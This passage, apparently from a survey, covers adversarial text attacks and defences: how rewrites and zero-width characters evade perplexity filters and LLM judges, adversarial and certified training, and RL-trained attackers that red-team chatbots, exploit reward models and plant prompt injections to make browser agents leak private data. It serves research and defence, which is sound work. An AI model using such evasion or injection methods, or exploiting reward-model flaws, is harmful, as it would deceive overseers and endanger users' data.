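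The judge's failure on the rewrites is more informative, but it was also asked a harder question about them. For injections, the researchers asked whether the text contained an injected prompt, which is visible on the page. For rewrites, they asked whether it contained "subtle, intentional modifications", but the judge had no original to compare it with, and a reworded spam message may show no sign of having been changed.

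The false alarms suggest that the judge was responding to something other than adversarial changes. For every task and victim model, it flagged a smaller share of the dynamic rewrites than of the unaltered texts. When GPT-4o was the victim on toxic comments, it flagged 4% of the rewrites and 26% of the originals. The originals were spam, abuse and false claims, and the rewrites were more polite, so the judge may have been reacting to unpleasant content. An earlier prompt for detecting injections, which the researchers abandoned, similarly raised false alarms on 35% to 92% of texts from four of the harmful collections and on none from a collection of film reviews.

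The researchers also had GPT-4o paraphrase each adversarial text before passing it to the victim model. If the rewrites depended on a few exact words, as word swaps often do, paraphrasing should usually have restored the correct label, but it did so for only 1% to 25% of the dynamic rewrites. It helped least on hateful and toxic text.

A rewritten message that gets past a filter counts as a missed attack only if it keeps its original meaning. Some of the rewritten hateful tweets had become harmless, so passing them was not an error. The spam rewrites are better evidence of missed attacks, and perplexity filtering missed 91% to 100% of the dynamic ones. However, these often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers, and the researchers did not test the filters on messages with the real ones restored.

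The paper supports only the limited claim that perplexity filters and a general-purpose judge rarely catch these rewrites. It doesn't show that rewrites are harder to detect than word swaps, because the filter tests included no word-swapping attack. The researchers also didn't try detectors that track changes in the victim model's answer or examine the model's internals.

### When the generated text is the more fluent one

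The usual summary of a detector's performance across all thresholds is its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing. Below 0.5, it tends to give the clean text the higher score.

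In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested perplexity-based detection on documents meant to sabotage question-answering systems. These systems look up documents and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. The attack plants one document that cites invented disputes or uncertainty, so that the answer sounds helpful but commits to nothing. A language model writes the document and revises it over up to ten rounds. Because the document isn't based on an original text, this tests detection of fluent generated attacks in general, not of rewritten text.

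| Questions | Average perplexity, clean | Average perplexity, generated | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (Natural Questions) | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| Several facts combined (HotpotQA) | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| Finance (FiQA) | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On the finance questions, the generated document had higher perplexity than the genuine one in only about one pair in five, so it was usually the more fluent of the two. Flagging low perplexity instead of high would raise the AUC to 0.803. But, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the filter would then penalise the most coherent genuine documents. The reversed rule would also do worse than guessing on HotpotQA, so an operator would have to know in advance which rule to use.

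On HotpotQA, genuine and adversarial passages have almost the same average perplexity, although the AUC is well above 0.5. This can happen if most genuine passages have low perplexity and a few have very high perplexity, because those few raise the average, while the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Even on HotpotQA, the researchers found that any useful threshold would flag many genuine documents.

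A detector can also have a good AUC but a poor catch rate, because AUC averages over all false-alarm rates, including those too high for practical use. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports an example from the related task of telling machine-written text from human writing. Paraphrasing raised the AUC of five out of nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer machine-written texts at a fixed threshold. For Binoculars, the AUC rose by 0.081 while the catch rate fell from 74% to 68%. The most damaging attacks were simple character edits. Inserting invisible zero-width characters cut one detector's catch rate to zero, so an attack doesn't have to be fluent to evade software.

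### Whether anyone can trust an alarm

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 90 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 99 genuine messages, so roughly half of its alarms are correct. At the 10% rate in tests by Yoo and colleagues, it flags 990 genuine messages, and only one alarm in twelve is correct. Moderators who open each flagged message would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

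*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on product descriptions that sellers had reworded to get shopping recommendation systems to recommend their items. Existing detectors often either passed nearly everything or caught the attacks but raised too many false alarms. The paper's own detector, which outperformed them, is a language model that compares genuine and manipulated descriptions, learns which ones it got wrong and revises a written list of warning signs. It has an advantage over a general-purpose judge because it looks for one known aim, promotion, and learns from labelled examples of it.

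An attacker can also try to discredit the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a program that inserts words until the detector raises an alarm, while keeping the classifier's answer correct. A moderator then sees a warning about an attack that seems to have done nothing. The detectors' accuracy fell by an average of 20 to 71 points, depending on the detector and the texts. Three human annotators agreed with the detector on 41% of these texts, compared with 87% of unmodified ones.

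Calling these false alarms is debatable, because a program had altered the texts, even though they did not fool the classifier. The alarms are wrong only if the detector is meant to find texts that fool the classifier rather than any altered text.

As a simple remedy, Rusert proposes checking the classifier's confidence before accepting an alarm. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the classifier's confidence low, but this one leaves it high. The check restored much of the lost accuracy but let through some ordinary PWWS attacks that the detector would otherwise have caught. It would probably also let through attacks that push the classifier to a confident wrong answer, as HotFlip's character edits did on most news articles.

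## Training classifiers and scoring models on adversarial examples

Adversarial training is meant to remove the victim model's weaknesses, which a detector leaves in place. How much it helps depends on when developers make the adversarial examples, where the wording comes from, and which attacks they test against afterwards.

### The objective and the loop

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

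min over θ of E[ max over *x′* in *S*(*x*) of *L*(θ, *x′*, *y*) ].

*S*(*x*) is the set of permitted versions of the text *x*, *y* is the correct answer, and E is the average over the training texts. The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the version that the model handles worst. The outer minimum is the developer's task of finding parameters with which the model handles even that version well.

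There are usually too many versions of a text to search them all for the one with the highest loss, so developers run an ordinary attack instead. That attack may not return the worst version it has seen. In the invented attack on "the plot is dull and slow", the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.42 for "drab and unhurried" and 0.38 for "drab and leisurely". The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, which is 0.87 for "unhurried" and 0.97 for "leisurely". TextFooler returns "unhurried" because it is closer in meaning to the original, although the training objective uses the version with the highest loss, "leisurely".

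Developers usually keep the original texts in the training data as well. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, minimise the sum of two losses:

E[ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + α · *L*(θ, *x*ₐ, *y*) ],

where *x*ₐ is the text that the attack returns and α sets how much it counts. They set α to 1. In the example, the original review has a probability of 0.95 and contributes 0.05 to the loss, while the altered one contributes 0.87, so nearly all the pressure on the model to change comes from the altered review.

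Their training loop works as follows:

1. Train the model on the original texts for one epoch, a full pass through the data.
2. Shuffle the texts and attack them one by one, using the model as it now stands. Skip those on which the attack fails, and stop when the successes equal 20% of the training set.
3. Give each adversarial example the label of its original.
4. Train for one epoch on the originals and the examples together.
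5. Throw the examples away and return to step 2, until the model has had three such epochs.

Generating the adversarial examples takes up much of the training time. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 long film reviews. At that speed, attacking 4,000 reviews before each of three epochs would take about 58 hours. Yoo and Qi therefore built a faster attack, A2T, which ranks words by gradient in a single run of the classifier and checks similarity with a smaller model. It took 5,988 seconds on the same 1,000 reviews.

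### Making the examples once or remaking them

A developer can also run the attack once, on a finished model, and train a new model on the originals plus the results. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, call this offline augmentation. However, the examples target the old model, and the new one may have different faults. In online augmentation, the program attacks the current model at every training step, and half of each batch is fresh adversarial examples. Yoo and Qi's loop falls between the two because it remakes the examples once per epoch.

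Ivgi and Berant compared the two approaches on short film reviews, long film reviews and yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every attack used the same synonym list and the same filters, which were stricter than TextFooler's. They had 25 graduate students label original and altered texts. The students labelled 96% of the attacked long reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals, and answered 83.5% of the attacked questions correctly, compared with 89% of the original ones.

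In the table below, robust accuracy is the share of texts that a model still gets right after two attacks have each had up to 2,000 queries to change its answer. Best-first search is Ivgi and Berant's attack, which can return to an earlier version of the text when further changes to the current one don't help. The last column gives training time on long reviews as a multiple of ordinary training time.

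| Added training examples | Long reviews | Yes/no questions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1 |
| One random version per text, made once | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.5 |
| Eight random versions per text, made once | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8 |
| TextFooler, made once | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56 |
| Best-first search, made once | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60 |
| TextFooler, remade at every step | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58 |
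| Worst of many random versions, remade at every step | 68.5% | 66.0% | 249 |
| Best-first search, remade at every step | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271 |

The comparison is clearest for TextFooler. On long reviews, regenerating its examples at every step took about as long as generating them once and raised robust accuracy by a further 18 points. On the questions, regenerating them took about three times as long and added only four points.

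Random swaps did surprisingly well given how little computation they need. Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of searching for examples once is misguided, and that developers should add random swaps instead. The comparison favours random swaps partly because each text gets eight of them and only one searched example. When each text got one example of either kind, searched examples were much more useful on the questions, at about 62% against 52%. Random swaps do better on long reviews because they need no queries, so a developer can generate many more of them.

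Changing the numbers that represent the words, instead of choosing new words, took even less training time. FreeLB, which works this way, took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training and reached 62.5% on long reviews, higher than training on any set of adversarial examples generated only once. It reached only 55.8% on the questions.

None of this lowered accuracy on unaltered text by much. On long reviews, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.2% with the strongest training. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) also regenerated the examples in every training epoch. This reduced the attack's success rate, but accuracy on unaltered long reviews gradually fell. Ivgi and Berant's stricter filters may explain the difference, because they let through fewer examples with wrong labels.

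All of Ivgi and Berant's attacks choose from the same synonym list, so their results give little evidence about robustness to other kinds of edit. The model trained with best-first search also resisted a genetic attack, keeping 81.9% accuracy on long reviews compared with 54.1% for ordinary training. The genetic attack used a different search method but chose from the same synonyms used in training.

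### Results that seemed to conflict

The earliest experiments were discouraging. Jia and Liang's full method was too expensive to run on a whole training set, so they generated false-answer sentences without the crowdworkers' corrections and retrained a reading-comprehension model on them. Its F1 on their attack doubled from 34.8% to 70.4%, and its score on ordinary questions barely changed. They then changed the attack by moving the false sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and using new stock answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored only 39.2% on this version, compared with 34.3% for the original model, so it had mostly learned the pattern of the first attack.

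Training on examples from synonym attacks gave mixed results. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 examples from their genetic attack to 25,000 film reviews and trained a new model from scratch. The model classified nearly all the added examples correctly, but the attack succeeded as often as before on new reviews. They took this as a sign that their examples were varied.

Morris and colleagues then tested whether better examples would help. They attacked 9,595 short film reviews, which gave 7,382 examples with TextFooler's loose filters and 825 with their own strict ones. They added each set to the training data and trained BERT five times on each, from different random starting points. Neither set significantly changed the model's robustness. The loosely filtered examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the strictly filtered ones slightly raised it.

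Jin and colleagues reported that training on TextFooler's examples made models more robust, but Morris and colleagues suspect the gain was due to chance. Robustness varied considerably between their own five runs, and even between epochs of the same run, so a team that trained one model on each dataset could easily have seen a gain that a second run would not repeat.

Yoo and Qi did find gains against attacks that the model had not trained on. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets with A2T, and again with a variant that takes its replacement words from a masked language model. The table gives the success rates of three attacks on BERT before and after training with A2T, averaged over three runs.

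| Texts | A2T | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% | 87.5% → 70.9% |
| Short film reviews | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 82.1% → 80.4% |
| Customer reviews | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| Inference | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% | 98.5% → 97.5% |

The attacks' success rates fell in 59 of 64 comparisons, which covered both models, both kinds of training and four attacks from other papers. But many of the drops were tiny, and the large ones were mostly on long reviews.

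Much of the apparent conflict with Morris and colleagues disappears when results are compared on the same texts. On short film reviews, Yoo and Qi's training lowered TextFooler's success rate by only one point, which agrees with Morris and colleagues' finding of no significant change. On long reviews, Yoo and Qi gained 19 points against TextFooler, and Ivgi and Berant gained 8 even with examples made once, but Alzantot and colleagues gained nothing. This may be because Alzantot and colleagues added only one example for every 25 reviews, whereas Ivgi and Berant aimed for one per review. But a shortage of examples can't fully explain the lack of gains, because 7,382 examples didn't help on short reviews. The experiments also used different models and filters, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

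Some of the gain from adversarial training comes from more varied training data. When Yoo and Qi added back-translated reviews instead of adversarial examples, A2T's success rate on long reviews fell from 42.9% to 33.1%. Training on A2T's own examples lowered it to 12.7%.

How robust a retrained model appears depends on whether researchers test it on old adversarial examples or new ones. Yoo and Qi collected TextFooler examples that had fooled the original BERT on long reviews, and the retrained model classified 94% of them correctly. When they ran TextFooler against the retrained model, the attack still succeeded on 66% of reviews. The second test is more realistic because a real attacker would look for new weaknesses, while the old examples only test whether the model has lost its former ones.

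### Examples from language models and generators

If fluent, machine-written examples are better for training, a model trained on them should also resist attacks other than the one that generated them. A2T has two versions that differ only in whether replacement words come from a masked language model or a synonym list. Training on the masked-model version usually gave better protection against BAE, which also uses a masked model. For example, it cut BAE's success rate against BERT on the inference task from 76.7% to 60.9%, while training on the synonym version cut it only to 75.9%.

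The masked-model version also lowered accuracy on ordinary text for both BERT and RoBERTa on all four datasets. BERT's accuracy on inference fell from 90.3% to 87.9%. The synonym version left accuracy the same or slightly higher in almost every case. According to Yoo and Qi, this is because a masked model often proposes words that change the meaning, which makes the example's label wrong. Consistent with this, readers agreed with the original labels of BAE's and CLARE's texts only 55% of the time.

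Wang and colleagues compared CAT-Gen, which rewrites a product review for a different category, with two other attack methods. They split the successful attacks from the three methods into training examples and 1,000 test examples, then retrained the same type of classifier on each method's training examples. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Added training examples | CAT-Gen's examples | TextFooler's examples | Genetic attack's examples | Ordinary reviews |
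|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 91.9% |
| TextFooler | 52.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 92.7% |
| Genetic attack | 51.2% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 92.2% |
| CAT-Gen | 92.5% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 92.4% |

All of these test examples had fooled the original classifier. The values in the first row are well above zero because retraining the classifier, even without adversarial examples, led it to classify most of the TextFooler examples and half of the CAT-Gen examples correctly.

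Training on CAT-Gen's examples raised the classifier's accuracy on CAT-Gen's attacks from 49.3% to 92.5%, but barely changed its accuracy on TextFooler's examples (84.7% before, 84.4% after). Training on examples from either of the two word-swapping attacks, one of which is TextFooler, helped only a little against CAT-Gen. It did help against the other word-swapping attack, probably because both take their synonyms from similar lists.

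The 92.5% figure may also overstate the retrained classifier's robustness. If some of CAT-Gen's rewrites changed the sentiment, a classifier could score well by learning patterns in the generator's output, including its mistakes. The test also used stored examples instead of new attacks on the retrained classifier, and Yoo and Qi's results suggest that this makes a model look more robust than it is.

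Zhang and colleagues ran new attacks on their retrained models. They argue that unfluent examples are poor training material because they don't resemble real sentences, so a model can learn to handle them without changing how it treats real text. By this argument, their Metropolis–Hastings attack, which scores text for fluency, should produce better training examples than the genetic attack. The table gives each attack's success rate on long film reviews.

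| Added training examples | Genetic attack | Metropolis–Hastings | Metropolis–Hastings with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Genetic attack | 93.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 93.0% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| Metropolis–Hastings with gradients | 92.4% | 97.5% | 100% |

The ordering fits their argument, since the sampler's examples protected against the genetic attack slightly better than the genetic attack's own did. But every attack still had a success rate of at least 92%, so none of the retrained models was robust in practice. The differences are also small enough that the variation Morris and colleagues found between training runs matters. On the inference task, adding 250 gradient-guided examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised accuracy on unaltered text from 58.9% to 60.0%, while adding the genetic attack's examples left it at 58.8%. With 100,000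 ordinary examples, the two kinds of adversarial examples did equally well.

*Learning to Attack* (2020) also supports automatic generation. It retrained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on short film reviews with examples from a learned attacker. These examples improved robustness more than those from the evolutionary attack PSO, even against PSO itself. Both attacks search automatically over word swaps, however, so the result doesn't show how automatic examples compare with hand-written rules.

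### Testing each kind of training against each kind of attack

In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues ran the broadest test of robustness transfer, on three kinds of model that score text. A retriever finds passages for a search query, a reranker orders them, and a reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers started with a version of BERT for the retriever, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 for the reranker and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for the reward model.

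They trained copies of each model in five ways:

- **Simple edits** insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words, at random.
- **Gradient swaps** replace tokens by HotFlip's method.
- **Embedding noise** shifts the numbers that represent the tokens in the direction that raises the loss, without changing any words. The technical name is projected gradient descent.
- **Insertions** put an unrelated sentence into the text, or the search query itself into an irrelevant passage.
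- **Paraphrases** come from Google's Gemma 3, and the model learns to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores.

For the edits, the swaps and the inserted sentences, a penalty discourages any rise in score. If *s* is the model's score, *x* a text and *x′* the altered version, the penalty is

*w* · max(0, *s*(*x′*) − *s*(*x*))²,

where *w* sets the strength of the training. An edit that raises a passage's score from 2.0 to 2.5 costs 0.25*w*, and one that lowers it costs nothing. The training examples contain a single edit each, so they are far weaker than the attacks in the tests.

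The test attacks used simple edits, gradient swaps, swaps from a masked language model, inserted sentences and inserted queries. For the first three, the attacker edited irrelevant passages or rejected chatbot answers until they outscored the right one. At each step the attacker kept the 16 best versions and tried 16 changes to each, so an attack could score up to 131,072 texts over 512 steps. Inserting a sentence succeeded if it raised a good text's score by any amount, and inserting a query succeeded if it moved an irrelevant passage to first place.

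The researchers trained each model at low, medium and high strength and calculated the rank correlation between training strength and robustness. In the table, 1 would mean robustness always rose with training strength, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means robustness tended to fall as strength rose. The paper's signs for insertion attacks are reversed here so that a positive number always indicates improvement.

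| Model | Attack | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Embedding noise | Insertions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Simple edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Retriever | Gradient swaps | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Retriever | Masked-model swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Retriever | Inserted sentence | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Retriever | Inserted query | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
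| Reranker | Simple edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Reranker | Gradient swaps | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Reranker | Masked-model swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reranker | Inserted sentence | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Reranker | Inserted query | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Reward model | Simple edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
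| Reward model | Gradient swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Reward model | Masked-model swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Reward model | Inserted sentence | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The masked-model rows are the fairest test of transfer, because no copy trained on that attack. Training on simple edits, such as random typos and shuffled words, protected the retriever and the reranker against it more consistently than training on gradient swaps, which are chosen with full knowledge of the model. On the reward model, gradient swaps worked slightly better.

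Training the retriever on simple edits has a correlation of 0.87 with robustness to gradient swaps, but the effect is small. At medium strength, it raised the number of steps the attacker needed only from 16 to 20, and the attack still succeeded every time. The reward model gained much more robustness. The next table gives attack success rates on it at medium strength, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps. The combined method uses every kind of training except paraphrases.

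| Training | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding noise | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Insertions | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
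| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on insertions was the only training that reliably helped against inserted sentences. It cut their success rate from 21.1% to 0.2% on the reranker, and from 31.2% to 10.2% on the retriever. On the reranker, stronger training on simple edits made inserted sentences more effective.

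Combining the training methods gave the strongest protection overall, with a few exceptions. For example, the reranker trained only on gradient swaps resisted them better than the reranker with combined training did. Combined training did little harm to ordinary performance. Average search quality rose slightly for the retriever and the reranker, while the reward model's average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

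In this study, paraphrases written by a language model were the weakest training material. They weren't selected for fooling the model, so they are closer to back-translated data than to the output of an attack, and the result doesn't settle whether generated examples are useful. The most effective training came largely from rules that a person could write in a line or two, such as "swap two characters" and "insert an unrelated sentence".

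Masked-model swaps almost always succeed, partly because the search, as described, limits the number of steps but doesn't check whether the meaning has survived. In one example, 113 swaps made a passage about trees the top result for a question about whether caffeine is a narcotic. By then, the second half of the passage described rats that crave coffee. The passage still doesn't answer the question, but it is no longer obviously off topic.

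A reward model also faces something like an attack in normal use, because the chatbot it trains learns to produce whatever scores highly, whether or not the response deserves the score. Tamber and colleagues trained two chatbots from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model that had undergone medium-strength combined adversarial training. A language-model judge preferred the second chatbot in 46.3% of comparisons and the first in 42.6%, with the rest tied. Under another training setting, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These differences are statistically significant but modest.

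The main experiments test models of up to 3 billion parameters and don't cover models that write free text. Larger models aren't necessarily more robust. Among three public reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as model size increased.

### What a synonym list lets developers prove

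Adversarial training makes known attacks less successful, but it can't show that no successful attack remains. If attacks can only swap in words from a fixed list of synonyms, a developer can sometimes prove that none will succeed, which is one advantage of fixed lists over generators.

Suppose a classifier adds up one number for each word in a review and labels the review negative if the total is above zero. It gives "dull" and its three synonyms 2.0, 1.8, 1.7 and 0.6, gives "slow" and its three synonyms 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.1, and gives the other words zero. The lowest possible total is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the classifier must label all 16 versions of the review negative. This can be shown without testing each version. For a text with ten replaceable words and five synonyms each, the same method requires looking up 60 numbers instead of testing about 60 million texts.

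Neural networks make this harder because their layers mix the words together. Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues used, calculates lower and upper limits on each number in the network and passes these limits from layer to layer. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the lower limit on the correct label's score is above the upper limit on every other label's score. But the limits combine extremes that no actual text would produce together, so they grow looser with each layer, and the method may fail to prove that a robust model is robust.

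*S-GBT*, published in June 2026, limits how steeply the network's outputs can change and how sharply they can curve. Let *F*ᵢ be one of the outputs and δ the change in the words' embeddings when synonyms replace them. If *M* bounds the slopes and *T* bounds the curvature, then

|*F*ᵢ(*x′*) − *F*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ *T*ᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

If a single input changes by 0.5, and the slope is at most 0.6 and the curvature at most 0.8, the output can move by at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the correct label leads by more than 0.8, no permitted swap can overturn it. Training penalizes large entries in *M* and *T*, which pushes the model towards smaller possible changes in output.

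The curvature term can't tighten the guarantee in this formula, although the paper presents it as doing so. *M* already limits the slope everywhere in the permitted region, so if that region includes the points between the two texts, the first sum is a valid limit by itself. In the example, the output can change by at most 0.3. Penalising curvature may still help by making the model smoother.

The reported results are also measurements, not proofs. The researchers ran three synonym attacks on 1,000 texts that each model had classified correctly. Under one of these attacks, PSO, a convolutional network trained with the new method kept 90.7% accuracy on ten-topic Yahoo! Answers questions, compared with 67.3% for the best earlier method. The paper calls the 90.7% certified accuracy, but it only measures how often one attack failed, and another search might succeed on the same texts.

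The more robust model was also less accurate on unaltered questions, at 63.3% compared with 72.6% after ordinary training. The 90.7% counts only questions that the model answered correctly before they were altered, so it corresponds to about 57% of all questions. The same calculation gives about 49% for the earlier method, so the advantage over that method is smaller than it first appears.

Even a valid proof covers only the listed substitutions. *S-GBT* lets each word be replaced by its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding, and its guarantee assumes that the text keeps its length. The guarantee doesn't cover typos, added or deleted words, or changes in sentence structure. No comparable proof is available for everything a learned generator might write, because there is no list of its possible outputs to check.

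The guarantee can also be too strong. Chiang and Lee found that most words in such lists are not synonyms in the given sentence. A proof that the answer never changes therefore covers substitutions that should change it, and training for this guarantee teaches the model to ignore real differences in meaning.

The formulas in *S-GBT* also cover only convolutional networks and LSTMs, an older design that reads a text word by word. BERT and today's large language models are transformers, which pass the text through many more layers. Ivgi and Berant left certified training out of their comparison because by a transformer's last layer its bounds are too loose to prove anything useful.

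## Training an attacking model and a defending model together

TextFooler starts from scratch on every text, and so do the language models that rewrite a message and revise it after each failure. Reinforcement learning instead lets an attacking model improve from one text to the next, by rewarding outputs that mislead the victim model and making similar outputs more likely. RL-ATTACK trains a model this way to propose replacement words. Other attackers write whole texts, and some recent work trains the victim model at the same time.

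### An attacker that learns from its successes

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used this approach on a chatbot DeepMind built on Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model. Another copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier estimated the probability *r* that each answer was offensive. A question succeeded if the chatbot's answer was offensive.

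When the researchers prompted Gopher for a list of questions, 3.7% of the half a million questions succeeded. They then fine-tuned it on the successful questions and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using the reward −log(1 − *r*). An answer with an *r* of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.69, and one with an *r* of 0.99 gets 4.61.

A model that trains on reward alone tends to find one question that works and repeat it. Perez and colleagues therefore minimised

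α · (distance from the starting model) + (1 − α) · (reinforcement-learning loss),

where the distance measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. With α at 0.3, more than 40% of the questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". With α at 0.4, they were about as effective and as varied as questions from people paid to provoke a chatbot. The classifier both set the reward and measured the result, so some of the successes may be its own mistakes.

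### Finding flaws in reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker against reward models. Tamber and colleagues had edited existing answers, but this attacker writes its own. It looks for bad answers with high scores, and uses a second reward model as a rough check that an answer is bad. For a user's request *x* and an answer *y*, the attacker's reward is

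- *R*₁(*x*, *y*) − λ*R*₂(*x*, *y*) if *R*₁(*x*, *y*) > *T*(*x*);
- *R*₁(*x*, *y*) minus a large constant otherwise.

*R*₁ is the score from the model under attack, *R*₂ is the score from the second model, and *T*(*x*) is the average *R*₁ score of an ordinary chatbot's answers. If λ is 10, in the middle of the range the researchers tried, an answer that both models score at 1.5 earns 1.5 − 15 = −13.5. An answer that scores 1.5 on the first model and −1 on the second earns 1.5 + 10 = 11.5.

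Four annotators compared the attacker's answers with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the attacker's answer the higher score but the annotators preferred the ordinary one. Against three leading reward models, the attacker succeeded 100%, 83% and 79% of the time, while TextFooler succeeded 20%, 13% and 18% of the time. TextFooler is a weak baseline here because swapping a few synonyms seldom makes an answer worse.

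The attacker found a different flaw in each model. Skywork's reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the request. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and its 340-billion-parameter model accepted answers without punctuation.

The researchers then added about 1,000 of these bad answers to the training data, each paired with a better one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Chatbots trained with the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many training steps before their quality fell, according to language-model judges. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the chatbots worse, which the researchers attribute to the examples being too similar. The method also can't find a flaw that both reward models share.

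### Why the defender has to keep changing

Developers have usually trained models on a fixed collection of attacks from people, language models following instructions, or real incidents. According to OpenAI, a model quickly learns to resist the patterns in such a collection but stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Jia and Liang's retrained reading model failed in a similar way when the false sentence was moved to the start of the paragraph.

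Training an attacker against a fixed victim model provides far more attacks, but they may all be alike. The reason is visible in group relative policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The attacker writes a group of texts for one task, and each text gets a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then calculates

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation, and makes texts with a positive *A* more likely. If two texts out of eight succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A success gets the same value whether it uses a new trick or one that has already worked on a thousand other tasks.

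If all eight texts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from the group. Training therefore works only while each side wins some of the time. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses self-play, in which an attacker trains against a defender, a victim model that learns to resist the attacks. The attacker first goes through graded training so that the defender doesn't dominate.

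### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier use of reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in a browser agent. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is much larger. It started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. OpenAI repeats these steps:

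1. Choose a task, such as searching the web or editing files, and a defender from a varied group. OpenAI adapts many of the tasks from those it uses to train ordinary models.
2. Choose where the attack will go, such as one email or one search result, and what it should achieve, such as leaking private data.
3. Let GPT-Red write a text, try it on the defender, look at what the defender did, and revise. GPT-Red then submits one final text.
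4. Check that the text is one a real attacker could have planted. If not, GPT-Red gets no reward.
5. Insert the text at the chosen place and let the defender continue its task.
6. Reward GPT-Red if the defender does what the attack intended. Reward the defender if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task.
7. Update both models.

The fourth step limits what the attacker can change, as constraints do in a word-swapping attack. GPT-Red may change the text of a webpage, for example, but not the search tool that fetched it. The sixth step keeps the defender from winning by refusing every task.

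In an experiment with an attacker that did no training, revising the text after each of the defender's replies succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

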